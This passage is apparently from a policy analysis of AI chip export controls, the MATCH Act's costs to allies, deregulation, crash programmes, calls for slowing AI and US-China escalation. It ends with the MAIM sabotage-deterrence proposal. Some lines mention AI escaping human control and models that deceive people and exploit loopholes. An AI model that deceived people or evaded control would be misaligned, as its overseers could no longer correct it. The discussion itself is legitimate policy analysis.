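How old a chip has to be before it is safe to sell also depends on the forecast. In November Trump suggested that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer ones had superseded them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Huawei plans to roughly double the computing power of its best chip two or three times by then, so a Blackwell could be close enough to Huawei's best to compete for the same orders, as the market-share strategy requires. But if AI is taking off in 2028 or 2029, a large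 shipment of Blackwells would give China valuable computing power, even if Nvidia's latest chips were much better.

Another mixture allows weak chips and forbids strong ones, which works only if buyers cannot make up in numbers what each chip lacks. The RTX Pro order illustrates the problem. If the card stays below BIS's main threshold of 4,800 units of total processing performance, each provides at most 0.3 of an H100. Three million of them could still provide up to

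3,000,000 × 4,800 / 15,800 ≈ 910,000 H100-equivalents,

which is more than all the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The cards would probably be much less useful for training a leading model, since spreading the work over so many weak chips is slow and difficult. For running models they could add a great deal.

Washington could also let Chinese developers rent computing power that it would not let them buy. They would keep using CUDA, and officials could still cut them off quickly if timelines turned out to be short. One drawback is that Chinese companies use rentals to access Blackwell chips that they are not allowed to buy. The rules of late 2026 restrict rentals abroad but still allow BIS to license permanent sales of H200s inside China.

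## Costs to allies and to industry

The United States can't keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China on its own. ASML is Dutch, and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, competes with American firms in etching and deposition. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory used with them. If an ally doesn't adopt a US control, American firms lose sales while China can still buy the restricted products from that ally.

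The Biden administration knew the controls would reduce exports and damage relations. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published on Programmable Mutter, Henry Farrell quotes Graham Webster's reporting that officials bet holding China back would be worth those losses. Some of them thought self-improving AI might be close. Farrell suspects that this belief mattered most, because the losses would be trivial compared with a permanent lead. If self-improving AI is decades away, the losses are no longer trivial, and it matters who bears them and how long they last.

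### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

US export law covers some goods that foreign companies make abroad. It usually applies to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain products made with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines, so in 2020 the US government could use the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

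In 2019 the Dutch stopped ASML from shipping an EUV machine that Washington could not block itself because the machine had too little American content. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* recounts that Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse. In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

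Dutch and Japanese export controls are weaker than American ones in an important way. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers may not service machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would force allies to close that gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the April text would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and restrict sales, parts and technical support to five named companies, including SMIC and Huawei. If allies did not adopt equivalent controls in time, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their companies' machines. The Senate version allows 150 days for negotiations and up to 90 more in some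 circumstances, while the House version allows 240.

The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to track or keep inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

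The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that it goes "way too far" and that the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it. Germany and the European Commission have also objected. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) reports that Europeans also complain that Washington wants to stop European firms from selling machines to China while letting American firms sell it AI chips, and that they regard Russia as a more urgent threat than China. The AI Overwatch Act would partly address the complaint about chips, though H200 sales could continue.

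ASML still has a lot to lose from export controls, though less than it did in 2025. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) gives ASML's forecast of total sales as €44 billion to €45 billion, so the Chinese share is about €9 billion. At ASML's expected gross margin of 56 per cent, those sales would yield about €5 billion before research and other overheads, roughly equal to the company's net income in the third quarter.

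ASML could probably replace some of the income it would lose in China. It says its planned production for 2027 and 2028 will not meet demand, so other customers may buy some of the machines that China cannot. But much of the shortage may be in EUV machines rather than the DUV machines that China buys. Service income is harder to replace because it comes from machines already in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the service revenue at risk is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

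A ban on new machines would probably not affect Chinese AI until around 2030, but a ban on servicing could reduce Chinese production much sooner, because chipmakers depend on ASML's engineers to keep existing machines accurate. Congress has softened the bill, and instead of banning servicing, the latest text would require companies to get American permission to service restricted tools. If BIS grants that permission freely, the bill will antagonise the Dutch without having much effect on AI that arrives before 2030.

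A strict service ban could backfire if AI arrives later. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports a lithography specialist's warning that ASML's idle machines would probably go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. The article adds that China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Without new DUV machines, China could not expand that production, so buyers who have nothing to do with AI would pay more.

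Amuse on X prefers bargaining to a statutory deadline. It argues that Washington should stay free to trade concessions for the kind of cooperation seen in September 2024, when the Dutch took over the licensing of two DUV models that the United States had been controlling. That is a good example, but bargaining has left the servicing gap open for years. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 can't wait several more years for a Dutch concession. If it arrives later, there is time to negotiate, and a resentful ally does more harm because the controls need its help for longer.

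### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Tokyo Electron depends on China even more than ASML does. China provided roughly two fifths of its sales in the year to March 2025, by the company's own figures. Tokyo Electron has still grown despite the controls. RTTNews' *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026) reports that its half-year sales rose 41 per cent to 1.67 trillion yen and its net income rose 56 per cent, with AI data centres driving much of the demand. Japan has objected more quietly than the Netherlands, but The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes both governments as unwilling participants that have resisted American-style controls on end uses and on what their own citizens may do.

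The controls affect South Korea through its companies' factories in China rather than through its exports. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian. Analysts usually estimate that Xi'an produces more than a third of Samsung's flash memory and that Wuxi produces a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In October 2023 the United States let both companies bring in American tools indefinitely. In August 2025 it announced that this permission would expire at the end of the year, and it then replaced the permission with annual licences for 2026. A memory factory takes years to pay for itself, so annual licences give the companies good reason not to modernise their factories. The MATCH Act's ban on immersion DUV machines would, on its face, also cover Korean factories in China, unless the final text exempts them.

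In 2020, Taiwan's TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei, which had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue the year before. TSMC's revenue still grew by about a quarter that year because other customers wanted the capacity.

### New licences in Southeast Asia and Brazil

The November rule imposes a different kind of burden by requiring licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. BIS considers these five countries likely places for diversion. It will decide applications case by case, considering how well each government controls exports and cooperates with American investigators, according to ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*.

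Shipments to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes the result as a two-tier market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can expand in Singapore while local data centres apply for licences. The exemption has a security reason, since American parent companies are easier to investigate and punish, but to a Singaporean operator it also looks like protection for American competitors.

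Singapore shows why BIS worries about smuggling and why the rule can hurt innocent firms. Nvidia records 22 per cent of its global revenue there, but only 1 per cent of its chips are used in the country, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most of the rest go directly to other destinations. Some of those shipments may be smuggling, but many companies just do their billing in Singapore. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has offered to help American officials inspect data centres. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister told operators to comply but said he did not yet know how the rule would affect their financing.

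Both governments have little choice in the short run. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing import restrictions or blacklisting companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the department can also add countries to the current five. In less than two years, the five have faced a planned cap on their chip purchases, its cancellation, and then a licence requirement. A data centre planned in the summer of 2026 might have needed no licence when its owner borrowed the money, but needed one by the time the chips were due.

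### The order on Anthropic's models

Companies in the closest allied countries found in June 2026 that they could lose access to American AI even faster. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person, including foreign citizens living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The department did authorise release to certain trusted partners.

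The order was apparently a response to the models' hacking ability and had little to do with chips. It still matters for chip policy, because a government deciding whether to rely on American AI for its hospitals or cyber defences must now consider that Washington may withdraw any part of it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, share facilities with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models as a fallback. They don't think most countries can train leading models themselves, since the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the necessary computing power.

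If allies fall back on open-weight models, that could hurt American interests, because Chinese companies make many of the best ones. An ally that adopted Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, would have a model that was worse than the best American ones but still useful, and Washington could not switch it off.

The cost of this distrust depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, allies will have no time to build an alternative and will have to accept American AI on whatever terms the US government offers. An arrival in 2045 would give them nearly two decades to find other suppliers, and the events of one bad week in 2026 could influence what they build in that time.

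### What American companies have lost

The best-known estimate of the cost to American industry comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, some of them economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The paper compares American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls with similar suppliers whose customers had not. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected after the announcements, which removed $857 million from the average supplier's market value and $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

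Affected companies also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, presumably because they feared those customers would be next. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers made up for this with new partners in the United States or friendly countries. This is good evidence that a control can cost more than the sales it forbids. But the $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects the losses investors expected. It also comes from controls on many kinds of goods, mostly before the AI boom, so it can't be taken as the cost of the AI chip rules.

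The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) studied about thirty semiconductor firms and found no harm to innovation. That finding is compatible with lost profits, because a company can earn less and still protect its research budget. The AI boom also makes the CSIS result hard to interpret. If research spending rose because companies everywhere were buying chips, it might have risen more with Chinese sales. The result still counts against the strongest warnings that losing Chinese sales would leave American chip research short of money. The Cairo Review, for instance, puts the industry's costs at hundreds of billions of dollars and predicts mounting damage to research budgets.

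The cost of an export control to a company depends heavily on whether anyone else wants the product, as Nvidia's accounts show. When the US government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, because it had designed the chip for China and could not easily sell it elsewhere. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

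By contrast, in late 2026 Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but it has so many other customers waiting that it can sell them the chips it would have sold there. Suppose Nvidia could sell $10 billion of chips to China and would find other buyers for 90 per cent of them at the same price. The control would then cost it $1 billion in sales.

American toolmakers are more exposed. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) reports that China provided $2.89 billion, or 35 per cent, of Lam Research's revenue in the quarter that ended on 27 September, and that Lam says licence rules have already reduced its sales there. Hindustan Times argues that Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. Chinese suppliers raised their share of tool sales in China from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to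 an estimate by the broker Bernstein that the newspaper cites, and some of the customers who switched to them will not return to Western toolmakers.

Chip controls cost little in 2026 because of the AI boom. If AI keeps improving quickly, demand will probably stay high and chips barred from China will find other buyers. If progress disappoints, demand could fall, and the loss of Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia most just as the short-timelines argument for the controls also failed. For anyone who expects long timelines, a cost estimate made during a chip shortage is therefore too low.

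### Satellites after 1999

The damage from a strict export rule is hard to measure, as the United States has seen with commercial satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed soon after launch. Investigators later accused two American companies, Loral and Hughes, of helping Chinese engineers improve their rockets while studying launch failures. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites and their parts to the list of munitions, and from March 1999 the State Department licensed them under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

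The rule covered small components as well as finished satellites. A European company that used even one controlled American part needed American permission to export the satellite or launch it from China. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space (later part of Thales Alenia Space) responded with an "ITAR-free" satellite that contained no such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American suppliers therefore lost business from European satellite makers as well as from China.

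The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, claimed that the American share of the world satellite manufacturing market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. It estimated the lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies reported losing only $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of the rules between 2003 and 2006, or about $0.6 billion a year.

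The association's comparison starts four years before the rule took effect, so it includes losses that the rule could not have caused. The collapse of the telecommunications boom around 2001 also reduced orders, and European manufacturers were becoming better competitors anyway. A typical year had only a few dozen large commercial orders, so a handful of contracts could change market share substantially. The survey, by contrast, may undercount losses, since a company may not know about a customer that wanted to avoid American parts and so never asked for a quotation. The rule probably did serious damage, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the fall in market share.

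In 2013 Congress let the president move satellites off the munitions list, and most commercial ones came off in 2014, fifteen years after the rule began. Exporting them to China remained forbidden. Thales Alenia Space had already stopped offering its ITAR-free line in 2013, after some of the line's parts turned out to fall under the American rules.

Chip companies would find it harder than Alcatel did to remove American technology. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, and no foreign company can easily replace Nvidia's chips with something as good. But chip companies have the same incentive Alcatel had, and over twenty years a Japanese toolmaker could redesign many components. The MATCH Act would strengthen that incentive by extending American jurisdiction to foreign machines because they contain American technology.

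### Which costs end when the rule ends

Some of these costs would stop within months if Washington lifted the controls, while others would continue for years.

| Cost | What happens after Washington lifts the rule |
|---|---|
| Licence applications and customer checks | Stop almost at once |
| Chips refused to China but sold elsewhere | Little loss to recover |
| Servicing of machines in China | Resumes unless owners have found other engineers |
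| Chinese factories that have switched to Chinese tools | Mostly stay with their new suppliers |
| Foreign products designed without American parts | Stay on sale as long as they are competitive |
| Allies' distrust of American supply | Fades slowly, and only if policy is steady |

Let *a* be the yearly cost while a control is in force and *n* the number of years it lasts. Let *k* be the yearly cost that continues after its repeal and *m* the number of years it continues. The total is

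a × n + k × m.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control costs $10 billion a year while it is in force, and that lost customers and distrust cost $3 billion a year for 20 years after its repeal. If Washington drops the control after two years because its forecast was wrong, the total is $80 billion, with $20 billion before repeal and $60 billion after. Keeping the control for fifteen years costs $210 billion, with $150 billion before repeal and the same $60 billion after. In the two-year case, three quarters of the cost comes after repeal, so a promise to lift the control if AI arrives late saves less than it seems to.

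That calculation assumes that the lasting damage comes early. If customers and allies wait several years before they switch, a short control does much less harm. This is one reason clear, steady rules do less damage than erratic ones. Companies can tolerate a known restriction more easily than a licence they may lose next year.

The controls imposed since 2022 have already done some lasting damage that Washington can't undo by changing course. Keeping the existing chip controls for another year would mostly add harm that ends if they are repealed, at least while chips are scarce. The MATCH Act would do more lasting harm, because it would threaten an ally that already cooperates reluctantly and give Chinese toolmakers customers that ASML still has. The Act's ban on new machines would mainly help if transformative AI arrives after 2030, so its supporters need the United States and its allies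 to keep cooperating at least until then.

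## Deregulation, crash programmes and slowdowns

The other race policies work mostly inside the United States, so Americans bear more of the burden than Dutch toolmakers or Malaysian data centres do. Supporters of these policies can also argue that any delay to American companies during a critical window would be dangerous.

### Lighter safety rules

President Trump said in late 2026 that regulation could cost the United States its lead. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins". According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he accepted that some rules may be needed but named none, and he argued that winning would help with the risks.

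On 19 November Trump spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the wording as "globalist regulation". The first wording would mean he opposes American safety laws as well as international ones. That version fits his domestic record better, since his December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, though it exempted child protection.

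His administration has opposed general rules but restricted particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because its capabilities resembled those of the Anthropic models they had already restricted.

Trump's slogan doesn't depend on a forecast, because it would be as good a reason to race in 2045 as in 2027. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The Senate rejected a freeze by 99 votes to 1, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. Such a long freeze doesn't suit short timelines, because if transformative AI arrived in 2028, the states would have had to wait another seven years to pass laws in response.

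*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the fullest case against this kind of policy. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind it, that each month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could. He argues that this belief makes sense only if three premises hold, and that all three are false.

The first is that a burst of speed produces a durable lead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Abiri attributes such convergence to cheaper computing, published models, and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers. A country that drops its safeguards would therefore accept permanent risks for a lead of some months.

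The second premise is that safety rules slow developers down a lot. Abiri replies that China has its own binding rules for generative AI, and that good regulation can save time. For example, after Congress gave the US drug regulator new fees and deadlines, its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9.

Finally, the argument works only if being first makes the country safer. Abiri thinks deregulation makes a country less safe by exposing it to disinformation and hacking in the near term, then to AI-assisted biological weapons, and eventually to AGI that nobody controls. A lead over China does not protect Americans from a faulty American model, or from a criminal who downloads one. If every country reasons this way, they all remove safeguards and become less safe.

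Abiri claims that this holds whether AGI arrives in "five years, fifty years, or never", because precautionary rules have little downside if it never comes. That depends on the second premise, where his evidence is weakest. A drug review of 9.9 months is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI, and Chinese regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. His examples show that well-designed regulation is faster than badly designed regulation, but not that it causes no delay. His conclusion holds for rules that take a few weeks, such as reporting incidents or publishing test results. For slower rules, the date AGI arrives and the speed of takeoff matter.

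### When a few months could decide the outcome

The best reply to Abiri is that a small lead could still be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. Suppose a safety review takes two months and shortens an eight-month lead to six. The leader's advantage falls only from 1.6-fold to 1.4-fold if capability doubles every twelve months, but from 16-fold to 8-fold if it doubles every two months.

Abiri considers a version of this argument from Nick Bostrom, in which the leader's gains compound while its safety discoveries help everyone. He answers that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology benefited the countries that followed them. This comparison doesn't address compounding gains, since a chemical weapon doesn't help to invent a better one. He argues more convincingly elsewhere that nobody could recall or repair a powerful AI that had escaped control. A fast takeoff would also leave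 less time to notice and correct a mistake.

The reply also doesn't apply to every safety rule. A company in the middle of a takeoff would use its best model for its own research before selling it, so a review before public release would hardly slow that research. Scrapping such reviews therefore gains little, even on the assumptions most favourable to racing. A rule requiring tests before internal use could slow the research a great deal, and would also do the most to prevent a loss of control.

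Washington can repeal a safeguard faster than it can restore one. A president can reissue an executive order in a day, but an agency that has dismissed its testers has to hire and train new ones, and no law can retrieve a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. The Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's models quickly in June 2026 because export law already gave it the power, but a new power might need an act of Congress. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. A government that repeals a safeguard because it expects AI soon will have very little time to reverse the decision if the forecast is right. If AI comes late, the government can restore the rule, but the public will have gone without protection for little benefit.

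### Five races with different winners

"Winning" also has several meanings. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, builds on earlier work that distinguishes five races. The last column adds a judgement about how lighter safety rules would affect each.

| Race | What winning means | Likely effect of lighter safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Developing AGI first | May save weeks or months |
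| Economic adoption | Using AI widely and well | Mixed, since accidents put users off |
| Global ecosystem | Supplying the systems other countries use | Mixed, since buyers want both new and reliable products |
| Military and intelligence | Gaining national power from AI | Small, since armed forces do their own testing |
| Safety | Avoiding a race to the bottom that ends in disaster | Harmful |

Only the technology race has anything like a finish line, and some researchers doubt anyone would recognise it. Countries can't win the safety race at one another's expense, because a large enough disaster would harm them all.

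Jackson argues that reaching advanced AI starts a stream of benefits, which accidents and misuse reduce. The country with the largest net benefit wins over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI is worth 100 a year to each of two countries. The first gets it a year earlier but loses 30 a year to accidents, while the second loses 20. After n years the first has gained 70n and the second 80(n − 1). Their totals are equal after eight years, and the second is ahead from then on.

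Jackson's argument favours safety rules if AI's effects build up over decades. It is less persuasive in a fast takeoff, where the leader might use its first year to stop the other country from competing at all. The argument is meant for futures between abundance and catastrophe, where a country can arrive second without serious harm if it manages AI better.

### A crash programme

A government-led crash programme aims only at the technology race. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which took about three years from 1942 to the first atomic test. If Congress funded an AGI project in 2027 and the project took as long, it would finish in 2030. That would be too late under the shortest AGI timelines but well timed under slightly longer ones.

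A government crash programme could pool the chips of the largest American technology companies, protect their work from theft, and end the rivalry among American laboratories. These changes would matter more than any extra money, since the companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. People who want more caution might welcome an end to the rivalry, because a single project could stop to fix a problem without losing to a domestic competitor. But merging the laboratories could disrupt their research for months, and if the American lead is only months long, it could be lost in that time.

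Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind racing: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, national security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing too. A forecast of short timelines supports only the first. The Manhattan Project shows that a crash programme can continue after the last turns out to be false. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed and the work continued. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and an American crash programme might persuade it to start.

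If AGI turned out to be decades away, a crash programme would leave behind trained people, better security and computers that would soon be obsolete. It might also have spent years on the wrong method, a risk that grows when one project replaces many companies trying different ideas. Congress could stop the funding in any year but could not make China cancel a programme begun in response.

### Power stations and data centres

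An emergency build-out leaves more infrastructure behind, and it is slow. A data centre can go up in a year or two, but a large gas-fired power station usually takes at least three or four years, and a long transmission line can take ten. Companies shorten the wait by putting generators beside their data centres. Still, most of what the government approves in late 2026 will come too late to help AI in 2027, though it will help considerably in the 2030s.

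A power station can serve factories, homes and electric cars if AI falls short of expectations, but much of the money in an AI data centre goes on chips. Suppose a project costs $40 billion, with $28 billion for chips and servers and $12 billion for buildings and power equipment. After ten years, the chips would be worth almost nothing. If the buildings and power equipment last 30 years and lose value evenly, they would still be worth $8 billion, a fifth of the project's original cost, provided somebody nearby wants the electricity.

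During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, companies laid far more optical fibre than customers then needed, and some, including Global Crossing, went bankrupt. Later owners put much of the cable to use, so the country got some benefit even though many investors lost their money. If utilities similarly build power stations for data centres that never open, households could share the loss through their bills. Regulators can reduce that risk by making data-centre companies commit to years of payments before construction starts.

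Officials can end emergency permits at any time, but a power station built under one will normally keep running, polluting and using water. Local opposition is already considerable. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) describes the spread of data centres into small towns as an election-year issue that worries voters in both parties. Of the race policies, building new electricity supply depends least on short timelines. Waiving environmental review depends on them more, because a country with twenty years to prepare has time to do the review.

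### Short timelines as a reason to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that uses a short forecast to argue for an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. It says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories want the US government to support the effort so that a pause is possible, but they do not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

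Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry and that development should slow so that safety measures could catch up. According to ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. That month, in a letter published by New York State Assembly (2026), the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws also called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework.

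In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) writes that Trump and his allies dismiss such warnings as overblown or self-serving. It is reasonable to suspect the motives behind the warnings, because an agreed slowdown could protect the leading companies, but this doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

A more substantial objection is that slowing down might not make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge the argument that researchers need more capable systems to learn how to control them. If so, a slowdown would delay the solution as well as the danger. Abiri replies that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still struggle to correct them. He cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on safety rules before resuming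 them. The biologists weren't under pressure from a trillion-dollar industry, but Asilomar shows that a pause can be temporary and useful.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the same problem between two countries. In their illustration of the case for racing, each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

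Those payoffs leave out the danger of racing. Suppose each country that races adds a risk of disaster that costs both countries *c*. One country's payoffs become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −c |
| Race | 4 − c | 2 − 2c |

If *c* is below 1, racing is still better whatever the other country does. If *c* is above 2, holding back is better whatever the other country does. Between 1 and 2, each country should do what the other does, so a slowdown works if each can check that the other is keeping to it.

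The table does not include the arrival date. Trump says the warnings are about "things that won't happen", which amounts to a low *c*. Amodei and the letter's signatories think *c* is high enough to justify slowing down together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race, but they think a country can influence whether its rival does. A short forecast therefore supports speed if one also believes that the winner can control its AI and keep its advantage, and restraint if one believes that haste is dangerous and that others can be brought to slow down too.

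The date does affect whether there is time to arrange a joint slowdown. If *c* is in the middle range and AI arrives before anyone can verify an agreement, both countries may race even though both would prefer not to. Starting work on verification early is an inexpensive way to reduce that risk, and the methods will still be useful if AI takes until 2045. Whether to slow down depends much more on the forecast. If a slowdown proved premature, companies could resume training within weeks, but they would have lost the benefits of faster progress in the meantime. A country that slowed alone would also lose some of its lead. For example, a six-month pause would cut an eight-month lead to two months.

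Amodei can consistently support both chip controls and a slower pace because, if the controls lengthen the American lead, they give American companies more time to be careful. Someone who favours the controls for that reason would defeat their purpose by using the extra time to go faster.

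## Escalation between the United States and China

Whether two countries can slow down together depends partly on what each thinks the other is racing for. American race policies influence what Chinese leaders believe about American aims. Those leaders can respond to these policies with a faster AI programme, export controls of their own or, in the worst case, force.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one country protects itself in a way that makes another feel less safe. A race to AGI could create one in four steps:

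1. American officials say that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage, and they restrict China's chips for that reason.
2. Chinese leaders can't be sure how the United States would use such an advantage, so they have to plan for being shut out permanently.
3. They speed up their own AI programme or look for ways to stop the American one.
4. American officials take the faster Chinese programme as proof that China was racing all along, and speed up too.

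Escalation can happen even if neither country wants to dominate the other. The reason Washington gives for an export control also affects how much China has to fear from it. BIS's 2023 explanation of the chip rules gives Chinese officials reason to fear that their army will have worse computers, while Amodei and Pottinger's argument about the critical window gives them reason to fear decades of inferiority.

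Uncertainty about who is ahead makes the dilemma worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. In September Trump claimed a US lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while most measurements put it at four to eight months. Chinese officials have more reason to fear exclusion if they believe Trump. If they instead trust the benchmarks on which DeepSeek has nearly caught up, both countries could enter a confrontation expecting to win.

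States have sometimes started wars because they expected a rival to become much stronger. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a probability *p* that the United States would gain a decisive advantage if they did nothing, at a cost to China of *L*. Suppose also that an attack on American AI had a probability *q* of preventing this and an expected cost of *C*, including American retaliation. An attack would look worthwhile if

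p × q × L > C.

Against a nuclear-armed country, C is enormous. Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which keeps p low. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself. Evidence such as METR's November report raises p for anyone in Beijing who believes it.

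### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower dares to attack because the other would retaliate in kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

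Under MAIM, any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. Rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the leader could control its AI, since losing control would endanger every country and keeping it could let the leader threaten the survival of the rest.

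Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage is relatively easy and that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

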